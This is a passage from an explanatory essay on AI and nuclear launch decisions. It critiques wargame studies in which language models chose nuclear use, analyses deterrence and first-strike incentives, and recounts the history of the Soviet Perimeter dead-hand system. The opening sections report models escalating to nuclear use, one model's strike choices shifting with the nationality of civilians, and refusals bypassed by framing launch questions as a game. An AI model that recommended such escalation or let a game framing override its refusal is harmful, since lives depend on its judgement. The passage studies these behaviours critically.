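Critics of these studies point out that nobody dies in a game. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted by Jacobs, suggested that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, without mentioning a simulation. Touchent instead presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models had refused to answer direct questions about launching. Touchent's launch rates therefore partly measure how models behave once a game has made the question acceptable. This is a fair reason to distrust the percentages, but it is not very reassuring, because a language model learns about a crisis only through its inputs, and a person who wanted it to recommend a launch could call a real crisis a game.

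The prompts and rules can also push models towards nuclear use. In one scenario, about fear of a first strike, Payne warns the models that hesitation means annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The scoring rewards the side that escalates further, and a strategic threat gains full territorial weight only after somebody has used a nuclear weapon. An all-out attack could also win the game before the victim had a turn to retaliate, which removes real leaders' main reason not to attack. Given those rules, a high rate of nuclear use may mainly reflect models playing to win.

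War fiction in the training data is another common explanation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on non-fiction. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and official statements exaggerate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials often express doubts in private, but those discussions rarely become public. Touchent's Japanese result fits this account if Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, but Touchent could not inspect the training data. Training text cannot be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson got both restraint and nuclear use by changing the goal, and models presumably trained on much of the same public text behave very differently.

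It is also unclear whether the models escalate more readily than people, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players, and the experts in the Taiwan exercise had no nuclear option. Human players also escalate in wargames, sometimes to nuclear use. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models and not about how human leaders would behave, so the simulations cannot supply the missing comparison.

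Companies have since replaced all the models in Payne's tournament, and newer models may behave differently again. The studies show no clear trend towards restraint or aggression because each used a different test. An informal experiment suggests that more recent models are still sensitive to details. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

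### A disposition or an artefact?

The rates of nuclear use mostly reflect how the simulations were set up. One model's rate ranged from under 2% to 100%, so it cannot represent a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. The 95% figure from Payne's tournament is not the probability that an AI would start a nuclear war.

Some differences between models are real, however. In the benchmark, where all eight answered identical escalation questions, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. Studies also repeatedly find that models are sensitive to goals, deadlines and wording, which is probably the most useful finding for nuclear command. A model that seems restrained in calm tests may not stay so in a crisis, when it has been given an objective, time is short and its side is losing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 became far more willing to use nuclear weapons under those conditions.

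A better test would first separate the causes. To settle the question League and Dawson left open, researchers could run the same crisis in four versions, varying whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses its moves freely or from a list. They could test the effect of deadlines by adding one to an otherwise unchanged story. The rules should let an attacked state retaliate and should make a small concession sensible in some games. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, changing the country and checking whether the options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. They also want human experts to answer the same scenarios.

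NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise set in the Arctic that tested whether an AI playing Russia could pursue consistent goals over several turns, under limits on escalation, in a way specialists would find realistic. Passing such a test would not show that the AI gives wise advice.

In the most relevant test for a launch decision, researchers would give a model sensor reports from simulated attacks and simulated faults, along with the political background and the time remaining, and count how often it recommended launching on a false alarm. The alarms would have to be new, because accounts of Petrov and the Norwegian rocket are in the training data. If the model recommended no launches in 300 varied false alarms, that would be a much better reason to trust it than a good record in a war game, but still far less evidence than an automatic launcher would need.

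## Why fear of a first strike favours automatic retaliation

Opponents of automatic launch worry mostly about mistakes, while its supporters worry about a state that might be unable to retaliate at all if a first strike killed or cut off its leaders. Such a state cannot count on its leaders being able to make a careful decision, and its enemy may know this.

### When deterrence holds

Suppose a state is considering a first strike. It expects to gain G if nobody retaliates and to suffer damage D if somebody does, and it puts the probability of retaliation at p. Attacking is a bad bet if

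p × D > G

Nuclear retaliation does so much damage that even a small chance of it can deter an attack. If the damage would be 100 times the attacker's gain, a 2% chance is enough. A decapitation strike appeals to an attacker because it might make that chance even smaller.

Retaliation requires enough weapons to survive the first strike and an order to fire to reach them. If s is the probability that enough weapons survive and c is the probability that they then get an order, the probability of retaliation is p = s × c. The figures in the table are invented. The damage from retaliation is again 100 times the attacker's gain, so deterrence fails when p is below 1%.

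| Situation | Weapons survive (s) | Order arrives (c) | Retaliation (p) | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and leaders both secure | 90% | 95% | 86% | Yes |
| Leaders vulnerable | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | No |
| Leaders vulnerable, dead hand added | 90% | 95% | 86% | Yes |
| Weapons vulnerable, dead hand added | 0.5% | 95% | 0.5% | No |

A dead hand system can retaliate after a first strike kills a state's leaders, but only if the state's missiles survive. A state that expects to lose its missiles would need a machine that launches on warning, before the strike lands, and all the doubts about false alarms apply to that machine.

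The probability p is also the attacker's own estimate, so a dead hand deters only enemies who know about it and believe it works. It may not deter a leader who expects to die or lose power anyway. G depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it waits, so a state that thinks it is about to be attacked has much more to gain by striking first.

### Schelling and the burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asks whether this kind of fear can feed on itself. In the book version, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

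Schelling then builds a model to see whether rational players would behave like this. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If the other side's probability is 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so waiting is better. At 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so attacking is better.

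Striking first becomes the better choice when the chance of being attacked reaches 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack on a scale where peace is worth 1. If h is 0.5, that threshold is 50%. If h is 0.9, it is only 10%.

The two sides' fears do not build on each other the way the burglar story suggests. If both sides are below the threshold, both wait, and worrying about the other side's fears does not change that. If either side is above it, both attack.

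Schelling's model does produce a spiral once he adds imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system gives more false alarms, and in the model a false alarm provokes a real attack. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other faces a greater risk of mistaken attack and usually has a reason to do the same. They can end up in a position that both dislike. If the two sides are identical, and a surprise attack is worth less to them than peace, they would do better with no warning systems.

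An agreement to be less sensitive would be hard to check, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers are told to wait to be sure. A software threshold would be just as hard for a rival to see.

The model supports arguments both for and against automation. A dead hand makes a surprise attack less rewarding. If it cut the attacker's gain from 0.5 to zero and changed nothing else, striking first would be worthwhile only when the chance of being attacked was above two-thirds, instead of one half. But if the system can fire on a false alarm, the other side faces a higher chance of attack and has more reason to strike first.

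Schelling's own remedy was to protect the weapons. He thought 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. If neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, neither gains much by striking first, and neither has to react quickly to an alarm. Schelling even thought a state could benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

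### What feeds the fear now

In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen recounts how warning time shrank from an hour or more for Soviet bombers, detected by radar stations across the Arctic, to at most 30 minutes for land-based missiles and about 15 for submarine-launched ones. This history is solid, but most of the change had happened by the 1970s, so it does not show that automation is more necessary today than it was then.

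Andersen adds that hypersonic missiles could halve the time again, but that is less certain. The warheads of ordinary long-range missiles already travel at hypersonic speed. The main advantage of a hypersonic glider is that it flies lower, so ground radars detect it later, though satellites can still detect its launch.

AI might threaten the weapons themselves. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because an enemy cannot find and track them long enough to hit them. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that machine learning could help locate them by sifting large amounts of sensor data, and that uncrewed vessels might shadow submarines. They also warned that a disarming strike needs the weapons' locations in real time.

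In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, two former American officials disagreed about how soon AI might be able to find missile submarines on patrol. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, did not think this was close, though he said that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, was "profoundly worried" and would not bet on submarines staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. Both were making forecasts, and neither gave an example of AI finding such a submarine.

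An attacker would need to be very good at finding and sinking submarines to prevent retaliation. Suppose it has a 90% chance of destroying each one. A state with one submarine at sea would still have a 10% chance of being able to retaliate, and a state with eight would have a 57% chance. By the earlier example, even a 10% chance would deter an attacker. The 57% figure is probably too high, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design.

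Land-based mobile missiles may be in more danger. Vaddi described a launcher moving through a forest, and said the United States might have to use two or three warheads on it if its intelligence were slightly out of date. Armed drones already circling nearby could strike much sooner, without a nuclear weapon.

The New Republic reports that American plans for stopping missiles before launch now include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. It also describes forecasting software from Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract. In 2023 the software made about 32,000 predictions on many subjects, and about 25,000 were right. That 78% success rate would be far too low for a disarming strike, where one missed missile could destroy a city. But a rival that cannot inspect the software may still fear that it is accurate enough for a first strike. Shanahan, quoted in the article, thinks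 constant AI monitoring of nuclear forces would be especially destabilising for this reason.

A cyberattack could stop a launch order from getting through even if the weapons survive. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations against nuclear command could undermine deterrence in a crisis, though they think people generally exaggerate cyberwar. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes Russia as acutely worried about such attacks and China's smaller force as particularly exposed to them.

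The evidence on this point is thin. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that far too much of the literature rests on unfounded assumptions about what attackers can do and how leaders would react. In her view, the danger depends on how a network is built. If everything passes through a few central hubs, an enemy has more reason to attack them, and their owner has more reason to fear an attack. A single computer in charge of retaliation would be such a hub, so a badly designed automatic retaliation system could increase the risk of a first strike that it was meant to reduce.

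The attack on Iran in 2026 is the best evidence that decapitation is possible. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with much of the security cabinet and the Revolutionary Guards' command, using intelligence that The New Republic attributes partly to AI. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes did not test whether an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation, or would dare to try. Experts in DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) thought North Korea would conclude that nuclear deterrence works.

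In May 2026, news outlets reported that North Korea had ordered an automatic nuclear strike if an attack killed Kim Jong Un. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* quotes the clause, under which a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. The same sentence was already in the nuclear law that North Korea passed in September 2022, although many have read it as a response to Khamenei's later death. The constitution did change in March 2026, and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists stronger authority for Kim over nuclear forces among the main revisions.

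It is also unclear whether a machine is involved. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026), South Korea's intelligence service did not say whether North Korea has any automatic trigger. Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea, said that an officer whose job was to retaliate would now feel legally bound to do so. His description suggests a person with standing orders, a form of predelegation.

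A more speculative source of fear is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states have a motive for preventive war if they expect the winner to dominate everyone else. A state that expects to fall under a rival's control sees less value in waiting, which raises G in the deterrence condition. This effect depends on what governments believe about AI, and there is little public evidence of those beliefs.

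### What players did when they feared losing control

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used wargames to test how people react to a threat to nuclear command. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and sends in security forces. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

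The researchers randomly gave teams one of four sets of intelligence. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyberattack with a high chance of cutting the neighbour off from its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them. Some were in both positions, and some in neither. The descriptions of the two attacks were almost identical, including the uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

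| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

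Fear of losing control did not push teams into striking first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Confidence in a cyberattack was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the exploit used it, and teams often combined it with plans for conventional strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

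These results fit the deterrence condition better than they fit the burglar story. Teams became aggressive when they thought they had reduced the chance of retaliation, and they probably overestimated the reduction.

But the vulnerability also led many of the teams that feared losing command to favour giving launch authority to lower-level officers or automating it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Some teams meant this as a warning to the neighbour, which overlaps with the coercive use of automation that Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested separately in *Out of the Loop*.

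Schneider told Andersen that players who feared a total breakdown of command surprisingly often wanted to automate launch. Neither Andersen nor the published study gives the number of teams that did. Players rarely explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. Andersen emphasises the former heads of state and senior NATO officers who took part, but only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise, and 18% were students or in entry-level jobs.

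The game gave teams an unusually severe threat. Schneider and colleagues say such an effective cyberattack is unlikely unless a state's command system is highly centralised and has few back-ups. Nobody played the neighbour, so the game could not show whether announcing a dead hand would have deterred it. The game is fairly good evidence that frightened people find automation attractive, but it does not show that automation would have made them safer.

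### When would automation reduce the risk of war?

To show that automatic retaliation lowers the total risk of war, an advocate would have to show that it prevents more attacks than it adds mistaken launches. Suppose, for illustration, that a state faces a 10 in 10,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and that automatic retaliation would cut this to 2 in 10,000. Over 10,000 years, it would prevent 8 attacks on average, so it would have to add fewer than 8 mistaken launches, which is fewer than one every 1,250 years.

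The answer changes a great deal with the starting figures.

| Invented case | Chance of attack without automation | Chance with automation | Automation must launch by mistake less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 in 10,000 a year | 2 in 10,000 a year | Once in 1,250 years |
| Attack already very unlikely | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.2 in 10,000 a year | Once in 12,500 years |
| Submarines already deter most attacks | 10 in 10,000 a year | 9 in 10,000 a year | Once in 10,000 years |
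| Severe crisis | 1% a day | 0.2% a day | Once in 125 days |

The last row is the best argument for automation. A dead hand that leaders switched on only in a severe crisis could be fairly unreliable and still reduce the risk of war. But the leaders would have to judge the crisis correctly. If they switched it on when the true chance of attack was only 10 in 10,000 a year, the limit would go back to once in 1,250 years.

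The risk of a mistaken launch also depends on the type of machine. In a crisis where false alarms came on one day in 100, a launcher that fired on warning would exceed even the lenient limit of once in 125 days. A dead hand would probably launch by mistake much less often.

Nobody knows the chance of a nuclear attack with or without automation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls this the "0-n problem", because there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. Two or more states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has attacked another with them. By the same statistics that apply to testing a launcher, that record shows only that the yearly chance of such an attack has probably been below about 4%, or 400 in 10,000. The chance could have been 10 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000. How far automation would lower it depends on what a future enemy would believe about a secret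 system.

The rate of mistaken launches is no easier to establish. By the same rule, confirming that it is below one per 1,250 years would take about 3,750 years without one.

The calculation treats every war as equally bad, which favours automation. Suppose that an unanswered first strike destroys one country, while an answered strike or a mistaken launch destroys two. If all 10 attacks would go unanswered without automation, they destroy 10 countries in 10,000 years. With automation, the 2 remaining attacks are answered and destroy 4 countries, and each mistaken launch destroys another 2. Automation therefore reduces the destruction only if it adds fewer than 3 mistaken launches, rather than fewer than 8. A government that cared only about its own country would still use the limit of 8, and might build a launcher that made the world less safe.

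A rival may respond by building its own automatic launch system. A mistake by either system could then start a war, and the second system might prevent few additional attacks.

### Which states have the strongest motive

A state has most reason to want automatic retaliation if it has a small arsenal, sits close to its enemy and has few submarines at sea. An enemy might hope to destroy a small arsenal in one attack. Short distances leave leaders little time to reach safety or give an order, and a missile fired between India and Pakistan could arrive within minutes. North Korea also has a highly centralised leadership that its enemies have openly planned to target. Schneider thinks such a state would strike first if it became only slightly more worried that its command was vulnerable. North Korea's 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons when it judges that a serious attack is coming.

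A dead hand makes most sense for a state whose weapons would probably survive a first strike but whose leaders might not, which is roughly what Soviet planners feared in the later Cold War. Even such a state has other ways to make sure that a launch order gets through. If a state's arsenal is small and would not survive a first strike, a dead hand would have nothing to launch, and the state is more likely to be drawn to launching on warning or striking first.

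Governments may also want automatic retaliation because they distrust their own officers. McGuire thinks Russia has more use for an automatic system than the United States because its leaders are less sure that their forces would carry out a launch order. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that governments that fear a coup might prefer a machine run by a few trusted people to giving many officers the power to launch. McGuire sees little benefit for the United States, which has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and expects its crews to obey.

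The states with the strongest motive to automate retaliation may also be the least able to do so safely. North Korea and Pakistan have nothing like the American network of warning satellites and radars, so an automated system there would have fewer independent sensors to check a warning against.

Rivals of a state that fears a first strike could reduce its motive to automate retaliation by making such a strike less feasible, as Schelling recommended, but they have reasons not to. Vaddi said that the United States wants other countries to have a secure second strike, yet in a nuclear war it would want to find and destroy their forces. The United States is therefore unlikely to give up better ways of tracking submarines, and its rivals have little reason to believe a promise not to use those methods.

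## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without leaders

In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a strong motive to automate retaliation. It kept most of its missiles in silos and most of its command in Moscow, and its planners expected the United States to strike first. Perimeter was a back-up system that could send a launch order after the national leaders were dead. Work on it began in 1974, it entered service in 1985, and it stayed secret until after the Cold War. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from a few retired officers and engineers, who disagree about how much of the launch decision would have been automated.

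### Why the Soviet Union built it

In 1972 Leonid Brezhnev and other Soviet leaders attended an exercise that simulated an American first strike. The simulated strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. When officers gave Brezhnev a button to order retaliation, he turned pale and asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who was there, told the story to Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst who spent the early 1990s interviewing the people who had planned the Soviet side of the Cold War (Hines 1995, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*).

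*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all of the officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their evidence was that American silos stood close together with little protection, which made sense to Soviet planners only if the missiles were meant to fire first. American missiles were also becoming more accurate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had tested Soviet missiles for decades, told Hines's colleagues that the typical miss had shrunk from 4 km in 1960 to 250 metres in 1985.

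Kalashnikov also doubted that his own side could retaliate. In a report to the General Staff, he calculated that after an all-out attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. Two research institutes had put the figure at 6% and 10%. The main weakness was communications. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East, and by Kalashnikov's count the United States had eight fully protected command centres while the Soviet Union had none. Of every 100 silos that survived, he said, only two would be able to fire. Danilevich recalled that planners thought a tenth of the original force was enough to do unacceptable damage, so the highest of the three estimates only just met their standard.

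By the early 1980s the Soviet fear of decapitation had become more specific. PD-59, an American directive of 1980, suggested that the Soviet leadership would be an early target in a war. From December 1983 the United States placed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between the radar warning and impact. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the arms industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that the Pershings could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow, since they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. His department started keeping someone on duty at night.

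The Soviet government ordered Perimeter on 30 August 1974, more than six years before President Reagan took office, according to missilery.info, a reference site that draws on the design bureaus' own histories. The site says the original worry was enemy jamming of the links between commanders and missiles, a narrower problem than the death of the leaders. The first command rocket, a missile carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, flew on 26 December 1979. Testing ended in March 1982 after seven of the ten rockets set aside had flown, six of them with full success, and the system went on combat duty in January 1985. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), the magazine article that made Perimeter widely known, presents it largely as a response to Reagan. His policies may have given the Soviet Union more reason to finish the system, but they cannot explain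 why it was started.

### How it was meant to work

The fullest description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter and talked to Thompson about it in 2009. In his account, the system worked in six steps.

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is largely dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
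3. If they register one, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody who can order retaliation is still alive.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
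5. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off and broadcast the order by radio.
6. Missiles that have survived the attack receive the order and launch.

The officers in step 4 might include a minister sent to the bunker during the crisis, or might all be junior. They would bypass almost the whole normal chain of command.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2004 reference book edited by arms specialist Pavel Podvig, describes the legal side of the same arrangement. In its account, a command centre could launch with its own codes if three conditions held: equipment confirmed that contact with the supreme commander was lost, detectors recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the supreme commander had authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand. This is predelegation, or authority given in advance, with machines checking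 the first two conditions.

The rockets had to survive a nuclear attack before they launched, so their silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure of ordinary Soviet missile silos. In tests, a rocket climbed to about 4,000 km and could broadcast over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Engineers fitted new receivers to the missiles so that those in silos could launch without action by local crews. During testing, the government extended the system to submarines and bombers. Kataev said that planners assumed the missiles would by then be aimed at economic targets instead of American missiles.

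Perimeter was one of several back-ups. Danilevich listed five command centres that could each send the order, with the command rockets as the last resort. The Soviet Union also had flying command posts, converted airliners that could transmit through a trailing antenna 8 km long.

Every account of Perimeter describes fixed rules, such as a sensor threshold, a timer, or a test of whether a communication line still works. The system did not use AI, so the objections to learned models do not apply to it.

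### The exercise of 13 November 1984

Two months before Perimeter officially entered service, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched about 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like routine tests. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) later reconstructed what had happened from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which allowed the station to order a launch by itself. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew to within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 there. The SS-18 was the heaviest Soviet missile and, according to Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, could carry eight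 warheads of 600 kilotons each. The missile left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The exercise is good evidence that the last two steps worked, because American sensors observed both launches. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because the General Staff started the sequence and Perimeter's sensors had no nuclear explosions to detect. Blair does not say whether anyone at the radio station had to decide to send the order, and the witnesses disagree about this.

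The rocket in the exercise was also a different model from the one that first flew in 1979. Blair identifies it as an SS-20, while the earlier one was based on the SS-17, a silo missile. This matches Gorn, a mobile command rocket that the Soviet Union deployed alongside its SS-20s, so there were probably at least two kinds of command rocket.

### What the witnesses said

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains the interviews in which four former officials discussed the trigger. The table lists their accounts alongside those of Blair and Yarynich.

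| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | American analyst who interviewed designers and operators | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic |
| Yarynich | Colonel who helped build Perimeter | Officers in the bunker decide. The high command rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985 |
| Korobushin | Senior staff general in the missile forces, who led the flight tests | Automatic, with nobody needed to push a button, but switched on only in a crisis |
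| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on the arms industry | Leaders could launch the rockets directly, or unblock sensors that would launch them automatically |
| Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He designed the sensor trigger, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it and it "was never realized" |
| Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The idea was too dangerous and the military did not develop it |

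General Varfolomei Korobushin's testimony is the hardest to dismiss because he ran the tests. When Hines asked him about PD-59, he replied with some anger that the directive would have been futile, because a system called the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. He had little reason to mention a few officers in a bunker when making that point. Hines also asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, and Korobushin answered that it was not switched on.

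Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines that two senior figures in the missile industry had approved his sensor trigger, but that Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If so, Korobushin had helped to stop a device that he later described as working. He may have opposed Surikov's design and accepted another, or he may have been describing Perimeter loosely.

Kataev seems to confirm Korobushin's account, but his own is not independent of it. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in, six months before Kataev gave his own version. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing each other, but admit they could not always do so. Kataev also told Hines that the command rockets were operational by the mid- to late 1970s, although the first one had barely flown by then. By his own account, his department oversaw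 weapons development and production and had no control over what the military did with the weapons.

Surikov's testimony deserves more weight. As an engineer, he had little to gain by saying that the army refused his invention. He would have known if it had gone into production, though perhaps not if another institute had built something similar.

Danilevich was also well placed to know. Another general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Danilevich was among the best-informed people in the armed forces on strategy, while Korobushin knew the technology but not necessarily the wider plans. But Kirshin was answering a question about first strikes and limited strikes, and Korobushin may have been the better source on whether a piece of equipment existed. Danilevich's interview is also less clear than the table's one-line summary. He first described a rocket that would launch once seismic readings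 showed a massive hit, and later said that the military had rejected automation because it could start a war by accident. He may have been talking about two different systems.

Blair and Yarynich may disagree less than they appear to. Both had written about Perimeter since 1993, and they probably drew on some of the same knowledge. The "mechanical procedures" in Blair's article could be the same act that Yarynich calls a decision, since in both accounts nothing happens without the crew. Blair was more cautious in his later work, concluding in 1995, as Barrett reports, that the Soviet Union had only partly deployed its dead-hand procedures. In David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), duty officers also make the final decision. The chapter in Podvig's book finds that the automatic version was apparently never deployed, but it relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich, so it is more an expert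 judgement on their evidence than independent evidence.

Most likely, the Soviet Union built the command rockets and a bunker whose crew could fire them, and its generals rejected a version without the crew. The timing supports this, since Hines places Akhromeev's decision after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff, and Perimeter went on duty the following January. Hines did not draw this conclusion himself. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and perhaps a prototype, but that it was unclear whether anyone ever deployed it.

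### The automatic versions

The rejected "automatic version" may have been more than one design, because the sources describe different triggers.

| Design | Leaders switch it on | Sensors detect an attack | Loss of contact | Officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, according to Yarynich | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Sensor trigger, according to Kataev | Required | Required | Not mentioned | No |
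| Timer, according to the chapter in Podvig's book | Required | Not mentioned | Launches if no order to stop arrives in time | No |

The timer looks the most dangerous. Once leaders had switched it on, it would launch unless somebody stopped it, so a broken communication link could start a war even if nothing had exploded. According to the chapter, the risk that nobody could stop the countdown was an argument against this design. The system that Yarynich described does not launch by default. It shuts down if the crisis passes quietly, and a broken link has no effect unless there is also an explosion.

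The sensor trigger's safety would have depended on how engineers combined the readings. Korobushin described a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, which an earthquake could not produce. Kataev listed light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in the air, as if any one of them might be enough. Both men were summarizing in conversation, so the difference may be only in wording.

### Did it make leaders more patient?

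The best case for a dead hand is Yarynich's, who argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who receives an unclear warning of attack may launch for fear of losing the chance. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, nothing happens, and if it is real, retaliation still follows. Confirming that a bomb has exploded on one's own territory is also much easier than confirming that a missile has taken off on another continent. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the aim was to cool down "hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side. Unlike deterrence, this effect would not depend on an enemy knowing about the system.

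Suppose that leaders without Perimeter would launch on five out of every 100 serious false alarms, and that Perimeter cut this to one. It would then prevent four mistaken launches, and would make the world safer as long as it caused fewer than four over the same period. That is quite plausible, because Perimeter waits for explosions before launching.

Evidence that any leader behaved this way is hard to find. Perimeter could calm only leaders who knew about it and trusted it. Danilevich said that after the frightening exercise of 1972, the political leadership took part in no more exercises with nuclear weapons and never again seriously asked about nuclear strategy. Perimeter also arrived too late for 1983, the tensest period.

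The military also kept preparing to launch on warning. Korobushin was proud that an order could travel from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds and that missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. He said that the missile forces based all their calculations on launching before the enemy's warheads landed. Danilevich reversed Yarynich's argument, saying that good warning and fast missiles left time to gather several decision-makers, so an automatic system no longer made any difference.

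Viktor Yesin, who headed the main staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996, discussed Perimeter in a November 2018 interview translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. He said that by the time the system went into action, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike, a limit that applies to any dead hand. He also argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of striking first if the United States put new missiles in Europe. He believed that Perimeter worked, but he evidently did not think it meant Russia could safely wait to be attacked.

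The argument for patience therefore holds only for a state whose weapons can survive a first strike. The claim that Perimeter calmed Soviet leaders rests on the recollections of people who were close to the programme and had reason to think well of it.

### How it could launch by mistake

Barrett used a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the events that must happen first, to work out how Perimeter might start a war by accident. A working system must exist, Russian leaders must believe they are in a crisis, they must switch the system on, it must register a false sign of nuclear attack, and the officer must let the launch proceed. Blocking any one of these prevents the launch. Barrett did not estimate the probability of each.

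A false sign would require a loss of communications together with something that resembles a nuclear explosion, which could be an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere. About eight asteroids a year do so with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one with at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990 American satellites recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was.

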